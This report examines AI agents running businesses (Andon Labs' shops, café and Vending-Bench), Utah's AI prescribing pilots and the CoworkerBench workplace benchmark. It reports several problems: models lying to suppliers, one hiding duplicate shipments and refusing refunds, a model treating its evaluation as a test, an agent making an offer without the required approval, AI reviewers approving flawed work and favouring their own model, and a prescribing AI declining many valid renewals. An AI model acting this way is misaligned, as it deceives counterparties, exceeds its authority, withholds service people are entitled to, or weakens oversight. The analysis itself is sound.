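Profit is a useful measure because it covers the whole period, nobody has to grade the agent's work, and the agent can't do well by being good at only the easy parts. Few of the other trials test this kind of sustained responsibility for a result.

Profit also depends on things the shopkeeper doesn't control. Free drinks near the fridge reduce demand, for example, while office workers who enjoy the novelty of buying tungsten from an AI increase it. Without a human running a shop in the same position, we can't tell whether a loss is due to poor management or a poor business. The AI's $200 loss in the first month would be a good result if a person would have lost $300.

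The shop's profit also depends on who pays for human help. In the first phase, the agent's instructions set an hourly fee for physical work but no charge for questions. Suppose a shop earns $400 a month after paying for stock, and people spend 15 hours restocking it and undoing bad deals. At $30 an hour, their time is worth $450, so the shop loses $50 once that time is counted. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" but does not say how many hours it took.

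The machines in three cities aren't three independent trials, because the same agent ran them all. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning some machines to the AI and others to human shopkeepers with the same tools and starting money. Dozens of machines would be better than four, since one unlucky purchase can dominate a small shop's accounts.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses. In an announcement quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company called vending machines "too easy" for the latest models. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, in charge.

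Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. According to Fortune (2026), the staff work for Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay that doesn't depend on Luna's success. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes most daily decisions without human input. Luna takes strategic questions and problems such as broken tools to what it calls the Board.

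The early results were unimpressive. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one problem. In September, a Slashdot headline about a visit by the news site SFGate described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. However, many new shops run by humans also lose money, and a single visit is weak evidence.

In August, Luna's store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna repeatedly warned the employee and recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*), so "AI fires worker" overstates what the agent did alone.

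Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which is based on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, though the café had no stove. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window, according to Newser. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put the café's early sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went on setting up, so these figures don't show whether the café could cover its running costs.

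A newer project, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has AI agents invent their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. The 15 businesses it lists have made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. Santa Picked Up, run by an Anthropic model, has made four sales and lost $177. Judged by profit alone, it is doing worse than Exhibit Volume, run by an OpenAI model, which has sold nothing and lost $18.

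### The simulated version

Andon Labs built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before Project Vend. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It pays $2 a day for its location and goes out of business if it misses payments for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, season, weather and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, some go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

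The simulation starts every model under the same conditions and runs each one several times, which is impossible in a real shop. The scores below are average final balances as of November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
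| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The gap between the top two is smaller than the ±$1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra. The scores also leave out the cost of running the model, which is $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting those costs cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

The best model earns about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That estimate isn't based on people taking the test, and an ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less.

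The simulation involves no physical work such as carrying boxes, and its customers can't invent a scheme involving onion futures. It also lets an agent profit from conduct that would hurt a real business later. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Unlike Claudius, which lost money by being too generous, these agents made some of their money dishonestly, and the final balance does not separate that money from the rest.

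Some models also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulation calculates demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The model treated supplier bankruptcies as traps and complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the model's twelfth place. In a real shop, an agent that dismissed a genuine complaint as part of a test would lose a customer.

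## AI prescribing in Utah under loosening supervision

A wrong prescription can put a patient in hospital, which is a more serious risk than a shop making a bad purchase of metal cubes. Utah is testing AI prescribing in stages, with physicians checking every prescription at first, then fewer as evidence of safety builds up.

In Utah's earlier kind of AI prescribing pilot, the startup Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the newer kind, an AI from the company Nolla Health is allowed to write a patient's first prescription for acne, at prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

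Both companies needed permission because Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

### Renewing old prescriptions

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks up the patient's latest prescription in a database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

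Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

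The state has since changed the first phase so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. Under the original rule, with 250 patients and 192 drugs, physicians might have reviewed little more than one renewal per drug, and renewals of allergy tablets could have counted towards lighter review of blood thinners. If the new groups match the agreement's nine drug classes, physicians must review 2,250 renewals in advance. The class that prevents blood clots has only five drugs, so physicians would review an average of 50 renewals of each.

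### Starting a new treatment

Nolla's AI has to assess the patient's acne as well as choose the treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to select from preapproved topical treatments, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It has to block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

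Accounts of the stages differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes supervision that loosens in stages. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. The second stage has weekly reviews, and the final stage has monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", the conditions that should block a prescription.

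### What a clean record can show

A run of cases without a serious error doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies this to the stages in which physicians review every case, using the Doctronic agreement's original numbers.

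| Stage | Cases reviewed | Upper limit if reviewers find no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval before issue | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, approval before issue | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, review after issue | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, review after issue | 1,000 | 0.3% |

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for a cream whose usual side effect is sore skin, but even 0.3%, or one serious error in 333 renewals, would be alarming for a blood thinner. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, because the upper limit on the rate after *n* error-free cases is about 3 ÷ *n*. A single error raises that limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

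Sampling makes such a low rate even harder to show. If physicians review 10% of renewals, the AI has to issue 300,000 before they have reviewed 30,000. They could also easily miss isolated errors. In a month with five serious errors, a random 10% sample would include none of them 59% of the time.

The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in Doctronic's second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%. Physicians would then review only 100 of every 1,000 cases, and finding no errors in those 100 would still be compatible with an error rate of 3%.

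All these limits assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss half, the limits double. The cases may not be independent either. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI got a patient's allergies wrong, it could repeat the error in all three renewals.

Earlier cases would also be weaker evidence of safety if the AI changed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could tune it to approve more renewals. The count should arguably restart after a change like that.

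Nolla's hard-stop requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because it is tested only on patients who should be blocked. Suppose 15 of 300 applicants are pregnant or otherwise ineligible. Even if the AI blocks all 15, its true miss rate for such patients could be as high as 18%.

### Agreement is not outcome

Doctronic's results for its first five months come entirely from the first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of them approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

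The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agree with the AI, because a second physician gave an opinion only when the first refused a recommendation. If each physician independently approved 80% of the recommendations, at least one of the two would approve 96%. The physicians were also Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it means less if physicians often disagree with each other.

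The AI was often too cautious. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations unnecessary. Erring toward caution is usually safer, but patients who have to wait may run out of medicine.

A physician's agreement with the AI doesn't show that the patient had a good outcome. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, a physician reading the record could make the same mistake. Physicians can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI, and a simple agreement rate would count those cases against it. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior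 in 36% of cases.

Patients need their blood pressure to stay under control, and they need somebody to notice side effects, perhaps months later. Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, but its benchmarks for the first two phases cover approvals, agreement, escalations and technical success. Its plan includes a systematic review of clinical outcomes only in the third phase, once a year. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

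### Errors that never reach a patient

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

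Because physicians were approving every renewal, the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and physicians together, as in Alibaba's trial. If the AI made a serious error in 2% of cases and physicians caught 90% of those errors, it would make about five serious errors over 250 cases, but there would still be a 61% chance that none reached a patient. The physicians' records would show the errors they caught, but nobody would learn how much harm those errors would have done or whether a pharmacist would have stopped them.

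Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued makes those effects visible but exposes patients to them. Daily review would limit the harm, because a physician could contact the patient after a dose or two. With weekly review, the patient might take the wrong drug for seven days. Neither interval is long enough to reveal slow effects, and even acne creams usually take weeks to work.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to start the second, in which the AI would act before anyone had checked its decision. The state and the board have since formed a joint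 working group.

### Containing the cost of failure

Utah also limits harm by restricting what the AI may do. Its policy office is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The pilots exclude emergencies, unstable patients and controlled substances. Doctronic's drug list no longer includes flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. In Legion Health's pilot of psychiatric renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce rules out antipsychotics and requires the AI to escalate if it detects suicidality or signs of mania.

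These limits reduce what the pilots can show about economic generality. Nolla's AI makes a fuller medical decision than Doctronic's, but only about mild or moderate acne. Doctronic's AI covers nearly 200 drugs, but it only decides whether to continue a treatment a doctor chose. Neither system has to work out why a patient is short of breath, so even a perfect record in these pilots would not be evidence that either could. The US military's testers faced the same trade-off when they left most live fire out of their job tests.

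The state can expand the list of drugs gradually. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs, including diabetes treatments, once the system has proved safe. But each new group of drugs would need its own test cases, because a thousand safe renewals of allergy tablets are poor evidence that the system can renew insulin safely.

Cheap renewals can also cost more than they save if errors are expensive. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, gives Doctronic's fee as $4 per renewal. The company charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, so a patient who avoids one saves $35. By the expected-value formula, one extra serious error per 1,000 renewals would cancel that saving if each error cost $35,000. At one extra error per 10,000, the break-even cost would be $350,000 per error. The pilots' early stages are too small to distinguish between these two rates.

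The agreements leave patients free to sue. Each prescription is issued under a physician's licence, and companies must insure themselves against harm caused by the AI or show that they can pay for it. The state promises only that it won't take certain disciplinary action against Doctronic or the physicians named on its AI's renewals if the company keeps to its agreement. The risk of lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors, though a weak one for harm that patients never trace to a prescription.

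### Access, cost and medical objections

Supporters argue that AI will reach people who struggle to see a doctor. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of their area. Nolla expects its app to leave dermatologists more time for complex cases, such as patients at risk of skin cancer. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines properly, and about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But he includes being unable to afford the medicine in that difficulty, and faster renewals don't lower the price of the drug itself.

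Clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, according to Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should need access to a patient's health records by comparing it with the information clinicians routinely have for renewals. Usual practice is the right comparison for judging whether the AI can do the task, even if a full consultation would be better medicine.

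The licensing board warned that automated refills bypass critical clinical safeguards, Medical Economics (2026) reports. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. Sara Gerke, a law professor, argues in ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs federal review. The state replies that its pilots don't interfere with federal authority over devices.

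So far there is little evidence on whether the benefits are real. The state's three-month update contained anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but no robust measurements. The Doctronic agreement doesn't include a control group. For drugs that have passed the first phase, the state could randomly assign eligible requests to the AI or to a physician, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits over the following year. It would also need to follow people who never manage to renew their prescriptions, since supporters most want to help them.

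## From tasks to whole jobs: evidence from CoworkerBench

Each of Utah's pilots tests a single task, but much of a whole job involves dealing with other people, such as finding out who has to approve something, keeping a secret, or waiting for an answer. CoworkerBench, a benchmark Mercor released in November 2026, tests this part of work. An AI agent spends a simulated workday working at an invented company, where other AI models play its colleagues.

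*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 of these workdays, set in 60 occupations including customer service, auditing and logistics. The technical work is deliberately easy, so most of the difficulty comes from the 482 simulated colleagues.

### A day at a television station

The agent begins the day with a name, a position, an e-mail address and a folder of material such as the company handbook. Its work is already in its inbox or arrives during the day by e-mail, chat and calendar, rather than as an assigned task. Its colleagues have their own roles, authority and aims, and they may pressure the agent, refuse its requests or withhold information. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model gets as many turns in the day as a fast one.

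Afterwards, another AI model checks what the agent did against a list of things it had to do or avoid. There are 566 checks in total, an average of between five and six per workday, and the agent passes a day only if it passes every check for that day.

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings, send the new schedule to the department that places the advertisements, and keep the control room and newsroom informed. An advertiser has also lost its slot. Its contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the sales manager to agree in writing to a replacement slot before anyone offers one.

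GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the test, attempted this workday three times. It passed every check in one attempt. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot without the sales manager's approval. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it. In one of the failed attempts, Astra passed 11 of the 12 checks and failed only the one on the offer.

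### Passing once and passing every time

Barres and colleagues ran each task three times with each model. The table shows the results for some of the models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once in three runs | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
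| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 10.0% |

Which column matters depends on how the employer uses the AI. The 84.0% is the relevant figure for someone who asks for three drafts of a report and can recognise the best one. An agent that e-mails customers has only one attempt at each day, and its employer needs every day to go well. Opus 5.5 passed at least once slightly more often than Gemini 4 Carbon but passed every time much less often, so a leaderboard based on the best of three attempts would rank the less reliable model higher.

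If Astra had the same 68.2% chance on every run of every task, it would pass about 32% of tasks three times out of three and 97% at least once. It actually passed half of them every time and 84% at least once, because its chance of passing varies by task. An employer could therefore get better results than the average by finding out which tasks suit it. Three passes are weak evidence about any one task, though. An agent that handles a task correctly only 80% of the time would still pass three times in a row about half the time.

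The best single-run score more than tripled in the seven months between the releases of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra's current version in November.

### Technical work and discretion

Barres and colleagues call a check technical if the agent can pass it alone, using what it already has. They call it organisational if what the agent must do depends on its relationship to other people. Updating the listings correctly is technical, and waiting for the sales manager is organisational.

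On average, the models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. Among the organisational checks, they did worst on those that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private, passing 61.3%. The most common failure was refusing to share a secret but hedging in a way that gave it away.

At higher reasoning settings, the models failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

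General ability was also a poor guide to discretion. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' results with an index from Epoch AI that combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The index correlated at 0.30 with how well models kept confidences and at 0.87 with how well they did on everything else. A company that picked the model with the best general scores could still get one that keeps confidences poorly.

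The evidence for this is thin, because only 36 checks involve keeping confidences and human reviewers agreed on them less than on the others. Barres and colleagues also used four of the 15 models to select the tasks. Without those four and two newer versions of them, the gap between the correlations shrinks enough that chance could explain it. The strongest models kept more confidences than the weakest, but the three strongest setups failed 31% of the checks on keeping confidences, compared with 8% of the other checks.

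### Professionals in the agent's place

People fail some of these workdays too. Barres and colleagues measured how often by having 54 American professionals in business and financial operations, most of whom had managed people, do 36 of the tasks. The professionals worked in the same simulated company, with the same colleagues, and faced the same checks. They earned $100 per workday plus up to $50 for the checks they met.

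In one part of the study, 21 people worked on the same eight tasks, half the time with an AI assistant based on an earlier version of Astra. Without the assistant, they met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. With it, they met 59.6% and fully passed 24.4%. The current Astra, working alone on those tasks, met 79.1% and fully passed 54.0%.

The next table shows the share of checks that people and AI agents passed on the same tasks. It covers a larger group of workdays, and people had the assistant on about two-thirds of them.

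| Kind of check | Professionals | Average AI agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The study put the professionals at a large disadvantage, so its results don't show that Astra is already a better colleague than most people. The simulated clock ran at eight times normal speed for the professionals, so they had at most an hour to get through a full day at an unfamiliar company. The agents could read a whole handbook in a single 30-second turn. The assistant also couldn't open spreadsheets or documents.

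The participants thought they would have done better at work. They explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would definitely or probably have met 204 of them in their own job. If the same proportion held for all missed checks, the people working alone would have met about 83% of checks, slightly more than Astra. However, participants overestimated their scores by 27 percentage points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to how well they had done.

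A fairer comparison would use people who have held the job for a year, working at normal speed. An employer deciding whether to replace an experienced programming director needs to know how often that director makes unauthorised offers, and CoworkerBench doesn't measure this.

### Simulated colleagues, an AI judge and selected tasks

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast and cheap model, played all the colleagues. When Barres and colleagues replaced it with either of two other models, the scores of the three agents they tested did not change significantly, though with only 30 tasks they could have missed a change of several points. Both replacements were also language models, and the professionals complained that the colleagues were more terse and formal than real ones. A real sales manager might also forget to reply, or approve the offer in person and later deny it.

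The same DeepSeek model graded the workdays. On single checks, it agreed with a human reviewer 93.1% of the time, more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other (90.4%). On whole workdays, it was somewhat lenient. After discussion, human reviewers failed eight of the 73 workdays it had passed and passed none that it had failed. If the same share of Astra's passes (11%) were wrong, Astra's single-run score would drop from 68% to about 61%. Barres and colleagues don't make this correction, because the reviewed workdays came from earlier runs of two other models.

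The choice of tasks affects the scores more. AI coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of these at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. CoworkerBench scores are therefore a poor guide to how often AI would get through an ordinary workday, as are those of the Remote Labor Index, which left out most writing. The real proportion of workdays as tricky as those in the benchmark is unknown, but if it were one in five and Astra always handled the rest, Astra would be reliable on 90% of workdays instead of 50%.

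The benchmark also averages fewer than two tasks per occupation (100 tasks across 60 occupations), so it can't show whether AI could work as an auditor. Each task lasts only one day, so an agent that passes could still have the trouble Claudius had running its shop, where mistakes built up over weeks.

### Twenty steps at 95%

The arithmetic that applied to the parts of the apartment project also applies to whole jobs. Suppose that a piece of work has 20 steps, that the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. The chance that all 20 steps go right is:

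0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete all 20 steps without an error 95% of the time, the AI would have to do each step correctly about 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. We can test the first assumption with CoworkerBench's results. Astra passed about 92% of its checks. With 5.66 checks in the average workday, it would pass about 62% of workdays if errors were independent, and it passed 68%. For Opus 5.5, the prediction and the result are both 47%. Multiplying the rates therefore works fairly well for a single day, although this test is approximate because some checks are much harder than others.

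Over a longer job, errors are more likely to share a cause. An AI may get every later step right or every later step wrong, depending on whether it read the brief correctly at the start. The table compares three cases in which the AI gets 95% of steps right on average. In the middle case, a shared cause ruins all 20 steps in 2.5% of jobs, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Source of the errors | Jobs with no errors | Average errors per job |
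|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 36% | 1 |
| Shared cause and independent errors | 58% | 1 |
| Shared cause only | 95% | 1 |

When errors are correlated, more jobs are completed without any, but the total number of errors stays the same, so the jobs that do have errors are much worse. That could suit an animation studio, which can throw away a ruined video and start again, more than a payroll department, where an AI that misapplied a tax rule would underpay everybody in the same month.

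### Catching errors in time

Repairing errors can help more than correlation does. If somebody finds and fixes 80% of the errors before they matter, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a clean job rises from 36% to 82%. Raising that chance to 95% would require fixing about 95% of the errors.

CoworkerBench gives reasons to doubt that review by another AI, the cheapest option, is enough. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 workdays without seeing the checks and decide whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of them rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed days. The fifth, Astra, rejected 69% of the failed days, but also 30% of the days that had passed. Three of the five were noticeably more lenient toward workdays done by the same model.

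The television task shows why. The five models each read the two failed days three times and approved them in all 30 readings. In 19 of those readings, the model described the unauthorised offer and judged it correct. Fable 5.2's justification was that "the slot is hers to schedule". In these 19 readings, the models made the same mistake as the agent about whose decision it was, so asking them to look again would probably not have helped.

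In a separate test where Astra had the list of checks, it agreed with the benchmark's judge on 178 of 180 verdicts. An employer can therefore get useful reviews from an AI if somebody first writes down what the agent must not do. For the television station, that is one line about advertisers and the sales manager, but a new employee learns hundreds of such unwritten rules.

People can review the work too, if they have time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in the agents' sessions to waiting for a person. Anthropic's staff now build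 tools to monitor the agents instead of reading all their output, so some errors presumably get through.

The reviewer also has to catch mistakes early. A person can correct a wrong number in a spreadsheet at any time before someone uses it, but the advertiser read Astra's offer within the simulated day. After that, the station could only go back on the offer or find the airtime. Takeovers at Alibaba had a similar limit, because they didn't placate customers who were already annoyed.

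### The weakest step

When every step of a job has to go right, the chance of completing the job can't be higher than the chance of getting the worst step right. An AI that does 19 steps perfectly and the twentieth correctly 60% of the time completes 60% of its jobs, even though its average success rate across the steps is 98%.

In CoworkerBench, the three strongest setups failed mainly on organisational work. On tasks with both technical and organisational checks, they failed 305 workdays. Only organisational checks failed in 79% of those days, and only technical checks failed in 8%. If developers made the technical work flawless and changed nothing else, about 25 of the 305 days would pass, compared with about 241 if they made only the organisational work flawless.

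If an AI instantly does the work that took half of a person's time, that person can get through at most twice as much. If it does 90%, the limit is ten times as much, and the remaining tenth takes up the whole day. Moving from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, just as moving from nothing to 50% does. The last few tasks therefore matter far more to the economics of a job than their share of the task list suggests.

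A weak step matters less if the result is still usable. A poor cover page doesn't ruin a report, and a customer may forgive a slow answer that turns out to be right. The multiplication applies to work in which one failure spoils the rest, such as the apartment design on the Remote Labor Index. For other work, an average over the tasks is more accurate.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Barres and colleagues quote the economist Luis Garicano, "the task is not the job", when discussing what benchmarks show about jobs. Firms often have good reasons for bundling tasks into one job. For example, a programming director who has just rebuilt the schedule knows which slots are free, who has complained and what the newsroom was promised. Someone who dealt only with advertisers would have to ask about all of it.

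The effect of automating part of a job depends on which tasks are automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and it paid better. Inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations, leaving inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

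| Occupation | What computers took over | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | The simpler tasks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | The more expert tasks | −13% | +175% |

Other things changed as well, and online shopping must have created many of the inventory jobs. But Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its description are. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move the other way, because fewer people qualified.

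The same task can also be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a core skill for an editorial assistant but an interruption for a professor. If a trial shows that AI can proofread, automating that task could make the professor's job more specialised and the assistant's less so.

This makes it hard to forecast employment from trial results. AI could do 60% of the tasks in each of two occupations, and employment could still rise in one and fall in the other. CoworkerBench suggests that AI will take over the technical tasks of office jobs before it can be trusted with confidences and approvals. "Keep private information private" contains no specialised words, so Autor and Thompson's measure would probably class the remaining work as inexpert. Their framework would then predict lower pay and more people able to do the job.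 That seems doubtful, even allowing for the fast clock, because experienced professionals passed only 56% of the checks on this work. Some of what makes an employee valuable may be hard to do even though it can be described in ordinary words.

### Dividing the work differently

All of this treats the existing job as fixed, but employers can change it. Suppose a company owns five television stations, each with a programming director who works 40 hours a week. Each director spends 32 hours on schedules, listings and notices, and eight on decisions that need authority or tact. An AI that can do only the schedules, listings and notices would fail as a programming director at all five stations. The company could still give the AI that work and have one person make the decisions for all five, which would reduce the human work needed from 200 hours a week to 40.

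Splitting the job creates extra work, because the remaining director has to learn what is going on at each station and check what the AI has done. If that takes four extra hours per station, the company needs 60 hours a week, or one and a half people, and still saves 70%. The saving disappears only if the extra work reaches 32 hours per station.

This AI would score zero out of five on Mann's test because no station could hire it for the whole job, even though it does most of the work measured by hours. The people who hold these jobs therefore have little reason to be reassured that AI can't do the whole job.

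The company also has to keep the AI to its own share of the work, and Astra's offer to the advertiser shows that an instruction in a file may not be enough. The station's software could hold every message to an advertiser until the sales manager releases it, which would have prevented both unauthorised offers but caused some delay. This check is much less useful when an agent reveals a secret by the way it declines to answer, because the refusal looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

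This reply is stronger as a prediction about employment than as a defence of the claim that AI is general. An economically general system should be able to do work as employers already organise it, or at least in most of the ways they organise it. If a company has to redesign five jobs around the AI's weaknesses, some of the credit for the result belongs to the people who redesigned them and to the director who does the remaining work.

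### Interviews at 58 companies

Some evidence suggests that firms are already redividing jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies, reports that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* (2026) quotes one description of this as moving jobs "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish".

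*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating someone's job. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

One company had an agent check documents against its approval rules, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The agent doesn't have to do everything a reviewer does, because if it clears the simple documents, the company needs reviewers only for the rest. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. In that case, the task moved from analysts to executives.

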